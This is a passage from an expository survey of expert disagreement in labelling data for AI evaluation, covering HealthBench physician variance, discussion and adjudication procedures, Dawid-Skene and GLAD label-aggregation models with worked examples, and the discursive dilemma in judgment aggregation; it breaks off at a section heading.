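HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, offers a much larger sample of expert disagreement. Physicians judged whether an AI response to a health conversation met a written rubric criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments from 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

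To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each label as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met" and fitted the model

label = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician effect measures how strict or lenient each physician is overall, and it accounts for only 2.4% of the variation. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But a physician can be strict about one criterion and lenient about another, which an overall average hides. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, the share of variation attributed to the criterion fell by half and the residual did not change. Differences in standards therefore probably account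 for more than 2.4% of the variation, though these results show nothing like the gap between the psychiatrists.

The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' labels, mostly because responses meet some criteria more often than others, which doesn't imply disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled whether physicians disagreed on a case, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, so physicians dispute most criteria at similar rates. Better wording might still help, because the result would be the same if all 34 criteria were equally vague.

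Because the model has no term for the case, the residual combines disagreement with differences between good and bad responses that both physicians recognised. For two yes-or-no labels on the same case, the disagreement rate is twice the variance within the case, so a rate of 22.5% implies a variance of about 0.11. Subtracting the physician effect leaves about 0.108 of the residual's 0.1477. By this rough estimate, nearly three-quarters of the residual reflects disagreement about particular cases, and the rest reflects differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

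Few measurable features predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference. A model using features such as response length and criterion wording scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a model based on the meaning of the text scored 0.485. Physicians agreed more on clearly good or bad responses than on borderline ones, but this is partly an artifact of using the same labels to measure both quality and disagreement.

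The most useful clue came from tags that physicians had assigned to some of the conversations in a separate consensus process.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

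Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement (disputed cases divided by undisputed ones) by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity left them almost unchanged. Physicians also disagreed more often on cases that a separate set of tags marked as lacking enough context (35.3%) than on those marked as having enough (25.8%).

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect could be larger than this suggests. If physicians had disputed the cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing at the baseline rate of 13.2%, the table would contain almost a third fewer disputes. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement. However, the comparison does not adjust for the criterion being judged, and conversations with missing context may have called for criteria that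 are harder to judge.

The result for medical ambiguity is easy to overinterpret because the tag describes the medical question, while the physicians judged a response to it. Two doctors who agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled can also agree that a response explains this well. Some criteria may still have no definite answer when applied to a particular response.

### Why two ratings per case are not enough

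In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, exactly two physicians gave a label, and no physician judged the same case twice. With so few labels, mistakes and firm differences of opinion can produce nearly the same rate of disagreement. If every case had one correct label and each physician independently made a mistake 13% of the time, two physicians would disagree on 22.6% of cases (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). If physicians never made mistakes but were firmly and evenly split on 45% of cases, two physicians would disagree on 22.5% of cases (0.45 × 0.5). Both figures are close to the observed rate.

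More raters would help separate these scenarios. With ten physicians per case, random slips would usually leave one or two dissenters, while settled disagreement would often split the group almost evenly. Having each physician rate the same case again would be even more informative, because a physician who slips at random would often give a different label the second time, unlike one with a settled view.

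Borgohain and Mariathas call case-specific but consistent differences "pattern noise", and changes in the same person's judgment between occasions "occasion noise". They suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, based on a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Atypia is unusually hard to judge, so the range is a guess about HealthBench.

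### When experts cannot fully state their criteria

If repeat ratings are unavailable, researchers could ask experts what standards they use, as Jafari and colleagues did. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested how well such accounts capture experts' judgments. Nine experts from language research and the IT industry scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later described their backgrounds and scoring criteria, and explained their scores for several example proposals. The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

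One method edits the model's internal parameters using a few of the expert's scores and a written description of the expert. When the description covered only the expert's background, the edited model matched between 20% and 39% of scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Across all nine, accuracy fell by an average of about 3 percentage points, and the largest drop was 13 points. Adding the explanations as well also gave lower accuracy for seven experts than using their background alone.

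Lin and colleagues conclude that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some of their explanations may be rationalisations. But the model may also be at fault. It matched the experts' scores for innovativeness only 4.1% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 24 values. A model this biased is a poor test of whether the experts' explanations were accurate.

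The experts also changed many of their own scores when they re-scored some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Lin and colleagues don't state how many scores they compared, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. The result is a reason to collect more repeat ratings, but it is too little evidence to establish how much expert judgment changes over time.

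An interview can therefore suggest that an expert applies a different standard, but it can't prove it. Researchers could check the strict psychiatrist's stated rule against the ratings. If the psychiatrist followed it, only responses that say they come from an AI should have received high marks for boundaries.

### Is disagreement a defect or information?

Researchers disagree about what to do with these differences. Oortwijn and colleagues regard disagreement as a sign of a badly designed or described task, unless the purpose was to collect different viewpoints. They argue that people always judge by some standard, so a task that leaves the standard open invites disagreement. Their example is the phrase "missiles explode", which different annotators took to be true of some, most or all missiles. "Some" is right if the question is whether missiles actually explode, and "all" if it is whether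 they can, and the guidelines can specify which is meant. For data that will serve as ground truth, they aim for complete agreement and prefer revising the guidelines to taking a majority vote.

Their evidence is strongest for slips. In the task on history of philosophy articles, the annotators resolved every disagreement. They attributed 62% to inconsistent scoring by an individual, 21% to an unclear task or guidelines, 10% to uneven expertise and 7% to simple mistakes. But most of the questions were about whether an article explicitly described its method for finding sources, so differences in values were unlikely to affect the answers much. An annotator under pressure to agree may also give up a reasonable judgment and then describe it as inconsistent.

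Aroyo and Welty take the opposite view, that disagreement provides information about the item, the label or the annotator. They argue that detailed guidelines can raise agreement by making people give labels they don't believe. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her getting away from it. Aroyo and Welty would instead collect many labels and keep their distribution, which stabilized at about 15 people per sentence in their experiments. HealthBench usually has two people per case.

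Aroyo and Welty also make the much stronger claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but their own examples don't support it. In one, medical experts marked a causal relation between haemophilia and a joint disease because they knew it was real, although the sentence mentioned only a "relationship". Aroyo and Welty treat this as a misreading, which presupposes that a correct reading exists.

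Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, reserves the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, excluding errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right, but acknowledges that separating errors from informative differences remains difficult. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2020 to 2025, criticises the field for treating disagreement as technical noise.

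*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the right response to disagreement depends on what the labels are for. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one standard, such as a company's content policy, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, they record their own beliefs, so disagreement may be what the researchers want to measure, although errors can still cause some of it.

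In one experiment, 60 people in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group that received only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that followed detailed guidelines. The short definition therefore did not improve agreement. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the detailed guidelines very likely caused the higher agreement. This shows that people can follow the same rule, but it doesn't show that they endorse it. The annotators were also not experts applying their own professional standards.

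Oortwijn and colleagues' view applies best to disagreements caused by slips, missing information or unclear definitions, because experts would usually welcome the correction. Plank's view applies best when experts use different standards or the question has no determinate answer, since a single label would hide a reasonable alternative. Disagreement caused by missing information or unclear definitions is also informative, but mainly about what needs fixing in the task.

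When experts disagree because they apply different standards, how to handle the disagreement depends on what the ratings are for. A company that wants its chatbot always to identify itself as an AI can write this rule into the "boundaries" criterion and treat ratings that depart from it as errors. A regulator that wants to know how psychiatrists would judge the chatbot needs to keep all their ratings. Both would want to find slips, so both would benefit from asking each psychiatrist to rate some responses twice.

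## Reaching one label by discussion, adjudication or statistics

Even developers who want to preserve disagreement often have to settle on one label, because most training methods accept only one value for each concept or step. Annotators usually label independently first, then compare answers, rewrite the definitions that caused confusion and discuss the items they still disagree on. If discussion fails, another expert decides or the researchers discard the item. Statistical methods estimate the most probable label from the annotators' votes, without discussion.

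### Comparison, new rules and discussion

Some disagreements disappear as soon as annotators see each other's work. In *Concept Annotation for Intelligent Textbooks*, Wang, Chau and colleagues (2020) had three annotators mark the technical concepts in 16 chapters of a textbook on information retrieval, the science behind search engines. One was a doctoral student in the field, and the others were master's students who had done well in a graduate course on it. Each week they spent two to three hours tagging a chapter independently, then about as long in a meeting where they settled their differences and added rules to a codebook, the written guide to applying the labels.

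After two chapters, Wang and colleagues found that most of the early disagreement arose because an annotator had missed a concept but agreed, on seeing it, that it should count. They therefore added a step before the meeting, in which each annotator read the others' tags, found the missing terms in the original text and decided whether to add them. The codebook eventually contained ten rules, including one to tag "query" but not "long query", because "long" is too general. The team added no rules after the ninth round.

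All three annotators agreed on 2,647 tags before discussion and 3,175 afterwards, a fifth more. This increase fits the finding about oversights, but the count would also have risen if annotators had copied one another. Making them return to the text before changing a tag reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

Another approach is to clarify the guidelines first and then have annotators label independently. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for seven datasets of 1,500 items each in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*. In a pilot, ten professional annotators labelled about 50 items per dataset and sent in questions. The researchers answered them, revised the guidelines and then collected five labels per item from annotators who could not see each other's work.

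Agreement still varied widely after this clarification. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for sorting bills into 31 categories but only 0.39 for a yes-or-no judgment about privacy in text about diseases. Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement reflects the difficulty of the task, not different readings of the rules. A pilot of 50 items is too small to support that claim, since some ambiguities will first appear among the other 1,450. But because the annotators worked alone, the kappas, unlike Wang and colleagues' final count, measure how well people agree under the revised rules.

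### Exchanging reasons

Annotators of reasoning steps can also exchange written arguments. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of process reward models from 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The annotators had passed a competency test and had bachelor's degrees, which for the science problems were in the relevant subject. Before they started, a language model divided the solutions into steps of similar size, because uneven steps had made it hard to apply a common standard.

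Three annotators independently named the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none, and explained what was wrong with it. If they were not unanimous, two further rounds followed:

1. Each annotator saw the conflicting labels and the reasons for them, and either accepted another label or wrote a rebuttal.
2. Each annotator read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their own label.

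Sun and colleagues then kept any label that at least two annotators supported and discarded solutions on which all three differed. They also removed solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error. A wrong answer normally means that some step failed, so those labels were probably incorrect. But removing these solutions also removes errors subtle enough to get past several readers, which are the most important ones for a process reward model to catch. Altogether, the researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions.

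After reading each other's arguments, the annotators agreed unanimously on 72.0% to 92.1% of the solutions they kept, depending on the subject. These figures are not comparable with the 43.4% agreement that Yeadon's annotators reached independently when naming the first wrong step in physics solutions. In the subject with the least agreement, which mixed several kinds of logic, one of the three annotators still disagreed on 28.0% of the solutions. Annotators would likely have corrected careless mistakes during the exchange, so these disagreements probably have more to do with unclear definitions or different standards. The benchmark's final label records only the majority's choice.

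### False consensus

Discussion works best when disagreement comes from slips, missing facts or unclear definitions. When annotators apply different standards, they may still agree on a label, but only because someone gave way. The final agreement figure looks the same in both cases.

Suppose three experts each judge 80% of steps correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote would be right on about 90% of steps. If two of them instead deferred to the most senior, who is no more accurate, all three would agree on every step but be right on only 80%. Deference would help only if the senior expert were more accurate than the vote, say right on 95% of steps.

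Seniority may have influenced Wang and colleagues' meetings, where a doctoral student sat with two master's students. In LSR-Ben, when the annotators split two to one, the one in the minority could feel pressure to agree with the other two. The published results of these studies don't separate annotators who were persuaded from those who gave in.

Researchers can look for false consensus if they keep the labels from before the discussion. Some weeks later, they can ask the annotators who changed their labels to label the same items again alone. Those who were persuaded should mostly keep the new label, while those who gave way without being persuaded should often return to the old one. Hiding names also helps reduce false consensus, as in the LIDC-IDRI lung scans, where radiologists reviewed each other's marks anonymously.

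### A further expert

Adjudication takes little extra expert time because the additional expert reads only the disputed items. Suppose two experts give yes-or-no labels, each judging 90% of steps correctly and erring independently. They will disagree on 18% of steps. If a third, equally accurate expert judges those steps without seeing the earlier labels, overall accuracy rises to 97.2%. A majority vote of all three would be equally accurate, but the third expert would have to read every step.

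When a third expert reviews only disagreements, nobody reviews the items on which the first two experts make the same mistake. If each of the first two mislabels 10% of steps and half of each expert's errors are shared, both are wrong on 5% of steps and they disagree on another 10%. If the third expert then labels nine-tenths of the disputed steps correctly, 6% of the final labels are wrong, and five-sixths of those errors are on steps the third expert never saw. Sending the third expert a random sample of agreed items would reveal the problem.

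When annotators disagree about standards, the adjudicator's standard determines the label. In the Yeadon study, the lead author settled 42 of the 237 physics solutions, so the hardest labels in that dataset depend heavily on one physicist's idea of an error. Having no adjudicator can be worse. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, note that in computer-aided diagnosis a "super-expert" often decides when radiologists are evenly split, and that without one the usual method is to toss a coin.

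Discarding contested items avoids both problems but makes the dataset easier. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) created multiple-choice questions about what speakers in a conversation are thinking and what they will say next. After combining the judgments of 22 professional checkers, they kept 83.25% of the questions about thoughts but only 54.3% of those about what comes next. They treat the low figure as a sign of quality because the filter removes borderline conversations. They also report that specialists found the remaining questions clear, but the specialists answered only 20 of the questions about what comes next.

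### Sending experts to the cases that divide models

Some researchers now use language models to find the cases worth experts' limited time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a project that classified what mathematics tutors say to students. Over six months, two education experts had developed a codebook with 29 labels, such as different ways of guiding a student, and had agreed on labels for 4,032 tutor remarks.

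He and colleagues went back to the first version of the codebook and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 other remarks. A remark that divides the models may point to a gap in the codebook, so the researchers measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all six models choose the same label, to 1, when all six choose different ones. An even split between two labels scores 0.39, and one between three scores 0.61.

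The experts then gave feedback in three ways, and a language model used it to revise the codebook. In the first, they edited revisions the model had drafted. In the second, they answered its questions about how to apply the labels. In the third, they labelled contested remarks and explained each choice without seeing what the models had chosen. To test each codebook, the researchers had the six models apply it to the 4,032 remarks and compared the results with the experts' agreed labels.

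| Codebook | Time per expert | Match with the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Experts edit drafted revisions (best version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answer questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts label and explain contested remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

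Having experts label and explain contested cases worked best, while having them edit revisions drafted by the model achieved almost nothing. The model had drafted those revisions without knowing how the experts would settle a borderline case, and an expert may approve a reasonable-sounding rule without thinking about the cases it gets wrong.

The comparison makes the shortcut look faster than it is, because the experts gave their three hours of feedback after the six months of work and drew on everything they had learned. The test also measures how well language models follow a codebook that a language model revised, and the same wording might help people less. He and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one project and two experts.

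This way of choosing cases can miss disputed labels in two ways. Each contested remark went to only one expert, so the new rule reflects that person's view, and nobody would notice if the other expert disagreed. Remarks on which all six models agree may never reach an expert, even if the models share a mistake or the experts would be divided. In a separate check on 825 remarks, labels from three models were less accurate when the models disagreed more, so disagreement helps identify difficult remarks, but agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct or that experts would agree on it.

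### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

The simplest statistical rule is majority vote, which gives every annotator the same weight. It works well when annotators are similarly skilled and make different mistakes. Raykar and colleagues point out that it fails when several novices make the same mistake and outvote the one real expert. Giving more weight to better annotators would help, but measuring their skill seems to require the correct labels, which nobody has.

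*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. Its example is the patient record, which can contain errors even when nobody knows the patient's true response. The model assumes that each item has one hidden true label, that each annotator has a fixed pattern of errors, and that, given the true label, one annotator's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

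A confusion matrix describes an annotator's pattern of errors. Each row represents one possible true label and records how often the annotator gives each answer when that label is true. A yes-or-no judgment needs only two numbers per annotator, sensitivity and specificity. When experts check the steps of an argument, sensitivity is the share of wrong steps that an expert flags as wrong, and specificity is the share of sound steps that the expert passes as sound. A label with three values needs six numbers, and a five-point scale needs 20.

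The estimation uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts with a guess at the probability μ that each reasoning step is wrong. A common first guess is the share of experts who flagged the step. The algorithm estimates the experts' error rates from the current values of μ, then uses those error rates to improve μ, and repeats.

The E-step (expectation) calculates μ from the current error rates:

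μ = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the prior probability that a step is wrong, a is the probability of getting this set of votes if the step is wrong, and b is the probability if it is sound. Because the model assumes independent mistakes, a and b are each the product of the individual experts' probabilities.

The M-step (maximisation) then updates each expert's error rates, treating μ as a fraction of a wrong step:

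sensitivity = (sum of μ over steps the expert flagged) / (sum of μ over all steps the expert judged)

specificity = (sum of 1 − μ over steps the expert passed) / (sum of 1 − μ over all steps the expert judged)

The new p is the average of μ. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure", although Raykar and colleagues warn that it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. It is therefore worth running the algorithm from several starting points.

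As an example of the E-step, suppose 30% of steps are wrong. Expert A, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, flags a step. Expert B (sensitivity 0.5, specificity 0.95) and expert C (0.5 and 0.7) both pass it.

| | If the step is wrong | If the step is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A flags it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B passes it | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| C passes it | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.0675 | 0.0466 |

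Under the model, the probability that the step is wrong is 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.0466), or about 0.59, although a majority vote would pass it. A rarely flags a sound step, so A's flag multiplies the odds of an error by nine. B and C miss half of all errors, so their passes are weak evidence that the step is sound and together cut the odds of an error by a little under two-thirds.

The model also gives different weight to an expert's two possible answers. A flag from B would have multiplied the odds by ten, more than a flag from A, because B flags only 5% of sound steps. A single reliability score could not capture that B is worth listening to when flagging a step but not when passing one.

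The next M-step counts this step as 0.59 of a wrong step and 0.41 of a sound one. It adds 0.59 of a detected error and 0.41 of a false alarm to A's record, and 0.59 of a missed error and 0.41 of a correct pass to both B's and C's.

Small changes in the error rates can reverse a close result. If A's specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the probability would fall to 0.49 and the model would pass the step. Even with known answers, it would take about 140 sound steps to estimate A's specificity with a standard error of 0.025, half the difference between those two values. A developer who records only the more probable label loses the information about how close the result was. The probability can be kept as a soft label, but it doesn't mean the same thing as a vote share. Here, 0.59 is the probability that the step is unsound, assuming it has one true label, while 0.33 is the share of experts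 who flagged it.

### Item difficulty

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that an expert is equally reliable on every item, although a cardiologist may judge a claim about the heart better than one about the skin, and some steps are hard for everyone. The GLAD model, from Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, adds a difficulty for each item. The probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

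1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

An annotator with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly labeling an item with an easiness of 1, but only a 62% chance if the easiness is 0.25. As items get harder, every annotator's chance approaches 50%. The EM algorithm estimates annotator abilities, item difficulties and true labels together.

In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD gave the wrong label to 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for a model of annotator ability alone and 11.2% for majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles that online workers had labelled as spontaneous or social. Its labels matched those of two certified experts on 125 photographs (78.1%), compared with 115 (71.9%) for majority vote.

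GLAD has one ability score per annotator, so it can't distinguish a strict expert who flags too much from a lenient one who flags too little. It also assumes that every item has one true label, so it would treat an ambiguous sentence as a very difficult one. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* instead lets each annotator's reliability depend on the content of the item, which suits specialists who know different parts of a field.

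### Training the label model and the classifier together

Researchers usually estimate the labels first and then train a classifier on them. Raykar and colleagues do both at once. They replace the single prior p with the classifier's prediction for each item, so the E-step combines that prediction with the experts' votes. The M-step updates the experts' error rates and retrains the classifier on the new probabilities.

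The joint method was tested on breast scans of 75 lesions that four radiologists had rated and whose true diagnosis was known from biopsy. The area under the curve is 1 for a classifier that ranks every cancer above every benign lesion and 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.879 with the joint method, 0.828 with majority vote and 0.909 with training on the biopsy results. But the joint method was hardly better than majority vote at recovering the diagnoses themselves (0.944 compared with 0.937).

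The larger gains come from simulations. With one expert and seven novices, the area under the curve was 0.967 for the estimated labels, compared with 0.872 for majority vote. Raykar and colleagues generated the votes from their own model's assumptions, so this result shows what the method can achieve when those assumptions hold, which they may not for real radiologists.

Joint training also has a drawback for oversight, because the classifier helps to decide the labels that people will use to judge it. In the worked example, if the classifier gives the step a 10% chance of being wrong instead of the 30% prior, the final probability drops from 0.59 to 0.27, and the step is no longer labelled wrong despite expert A's flag. This may correct a mistake by A if the classifier is good, but if it has learned to miss this kind of error, the error will also be missing from the labels. Keeping the experts'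 original votes and testing the classifier against them would expose the problem.

### Shared training and shared errors

The assumption that experts make mistakes independently is the easiest to violate. Raykar and colleagues concede that radiologists' labels are correlated, for example because nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer. Correlated mistakes do more damage than this agreement on obvious cases. Two experts who trained in the same department may have learned the same wrong rule, and their agreement will then raise the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label.

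Suppose half of all steps are wrong and three experts, A, B and C, are each right 80% of the time. B and C trained together and always give the same answer, while A's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A will agree with B and C on 68% of steps (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Under the Dawid-Skene model, B and C can agree perfectly only if both are always right, so the model will estimate their accuracy at 100% and A's at 68%. More data won't help, because the model would fit any number of such labels perfectly.

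Majority vote would also side with B and C on every dispute, so the statistical model is no worse at choosing labels here. But it also gives the labels false certainty and wrongly rates A as the weak expert. Recruiting annotators from different schools or hospitals would protect against this better than adding more from the same school or hospital.

### Too few raters

The Dawid-Skene model also needs enough votes on each item to estimate how accurate each expert is. Suppose A and B judge the same 100 steps and each flags 30 as errors, with 20 flagged by both. A could be infallible while B misses ten of the 30 errors and flags ten sound steps, or B could be infallible while A makes the same number of each mistake. Both explanations fit the votes perfectly, as do many in between.

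With two experts and yes-or-no labels, the model has five unknowns: the share of wrong steps and two error rates per expert. The votes can fall into four combinations whose shares add up to one, so they give only three independent numbers, too few to estimate all five unknowns. With three experts, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is just enough if the model's assumptions hold.

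Pairing different physicians on different items, as in a large project with many physicians, helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The data then show how often each physician says "yes" and how strongly their answers correlate with their colleagues' answers. That gives two facts per physician, but the model has to estimate two error rates per physician plus the overall share of "yes" items, so it is one fact short however many items the physicians rate. Nearly all HealthBench cases have only two physicians, so a Dawid-Skene analysis would have to rely on the few cases with more, or on outside information. Raykar and colleagues let researchers supply such information as a prior belief about each expert, but with two raters that belief may largely determine whose label is chosen.

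### Dependent steps

Labels for reasoning steps cause another problem because the model treats each step as a separate item. Suppose an expert thinks step 4 of a ten-step solution is wrong and marks steps 4 to 10 as wrong because they all rely on it. If the other experts accept step 4, the M-step counts this one disagreement as seven false alarms by that expert.

Sun and colleagues ask experts only for the first wrong step. This avoids the repeated penalty but creates a different bias if researchers convert the answers back into step labels. An expert who finds an error at step 2 gives no opinion on step 4, so the only opinions on late steps come from experts who accepted every earlier step, and these experts will tend to be more lenient.

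Treating the position of the first error as one label with many values doesn't work well either. A 13-step solution has 14 possible answers, including "no error", so each expert's confusion matrix would need 182 numbers. Those numbers would also mean little, since step 4 of one solution has nothing in common with step 4 of another. Combining the experts' labels separately for each step can produce step labels that contradict the majority's verdict on the whole solution.

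### A minority standard looks like unreliability

The most serious problem for oversight arises when an expert disagrees for a good reason. Suppose five experts check mathematical proofs. Four flag only false statements, which make up 20% of steps. The fifth also flags true statements that lack a justification, which make up 30% of the remaining steps. The model will assign the fifth expert a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.7, because it counts reasonable demands for justification as false alarms.

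When only the fifth expert flags a step, the model assigns a very low probability to the step being wrong, about 1 in 10,000 if the other four experts have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. This is a fair estimate of the chance that the statement is false, but it doesn't measure whether a proof should justify the statement, which is what the experts disagree about.

The majority also has an advantage from the start, because the model's first estimates of the true labels are the vote shares. The votes alone can't determine which side is right, since they fit the model equally well if every true label is reversed and every expert's error rates change to match. Starting from the vote shares resolves this ambiguity by assuming that most experts are right most of the time, which is reasonable when they disagree because of slips but not when they disagree about standards.

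Other methods can penalize a consistent dissenter more heavily. If an annotator's labels are usually the opposite of the estimated truth, GLAD assigns them a negative ability and counts each of their votes as evidence for the other label. Whitehill and colleagues call such annotators "adversarial", though they note that the cause may be an honest misunderstanding. This protects a dataset from people who mislabel on purpose, but it could also turn an expert's considered objection into support for the label the expert rejected.

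*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a simpler rule from a working system that classifies products on shop receipts. Each annotator starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted vote and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. Ten disagreements in a row reduce a new annotator's weight to zero. But most annotators who usually agree with the vote gradually reach the maximum weight, so in a simulation the rule barely improved on majority vote, while the Dawid-Skene model did markedly better.

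Researchers can anchor these estimates with items whose answers they know, but those answers may also come from a vote. For VGGSounder, a benchmark of sounds and images in video clips, Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) created reference labels by majority vote among four experts. They rejected batches from online workers who scored below 25% on the reference clips, then used the Dawid-Skene model to combine the remaining labels. A threshold that low mainly catches careless work, while a strict one would also remove people who reject the experts' standard.

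The confusion matrices can still help identify a minority standard if someone examines them before using them as weights. A careless expert tends to make mistakes in both directions, but the fifth proof checker never misses a false statement and errs only by flagging too much. The strict psychiatrist in Jafari's study gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries, a pattern that a Dawid-Skene analysis would probably treat as almost uninformative. Either pattern is a reason to ask the expert what the label means to them before the model discounts their votes.

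## When majority views on steps contradict the majority conclusion

Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model settle each label separately. This can go wrong when one label follows from others, for example when a solution is sound only if all its steps are. Suppose a hospital's rule is to biopsy a lung nodule if and only if it has a spiky border (P) and has grown since the last scan (Q). Three radiologists read the same scans.

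| | P: spiky border | Q: has grown | Biopsy (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiologist B | Yes | No | No |
| Radiologist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each radiologist applied the rule correctly, but the majority's answers break it. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox because they first noticed it in courts with several judges. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), it arose at the US Supreme Court in Arizona v Fulminante, a case that depended partly on whether a confession was voluntary.

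With three or more premises, a majority can accept every premise even though everyone rejects the conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each worker rejects the plan because of a different premise, so a majority still accepts each premise. Three physicists could likewise all reject a three-step solution, each because of a different step. A vote on each step would then pass all three, and the dataset would record the solution as flawless even though no expert accepted it. This risk is realistic because Yeadon's annotators agreed far more often that a physics solution contained an error than on where the error was.

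It is less clear how often real panels face the dilemma, as *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) acknowledges. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives a simple model in which each person is equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither. In this model, the majority views contradict each other 9.4% of the time in a group of three and 21.6% of the time in a group of 11.

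### Why a different voting rule doesn't solve it

A stricter threshold, such as two-thirds, might seem to be the answer. However, List and Pettit proved that no method of combining yes-or-no judgments on linked propositions can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for any set of judgments the experts might give, provided each expert is consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which expert gave which judgments.
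- **Systematicity:** it decides each proposition only from the experts' judgments on that proposition, and by the same rule for all of them.
- **Collective rationality:** the result answers every question, contains no contradiction and includes whatever follows from it.

The three radiologists show why. Two of them accept P, two accept Q and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the method must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. So is rejecting all three, because the method then has to accept "P and Q" while rejecting P and Q individually.

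Aggregation is still possible under the theorem. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, interprets such results as showing that many methods are available and that each gives up something different. But giving up a condition doesn't guarantee consistency. The Dawid-Skene model, for example, gives up anonymity by allowing experts to have different weights, but it can reproduce the contradiction in the table if it estimates the same error rates for everyone.

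The problem also arises with scales and measurements. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three economists who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. The median estimates of the first two are 106,000 euros and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Dietrich and List prove a similar impossibility theorem for problems in which three or more quantities constrain one another.

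### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

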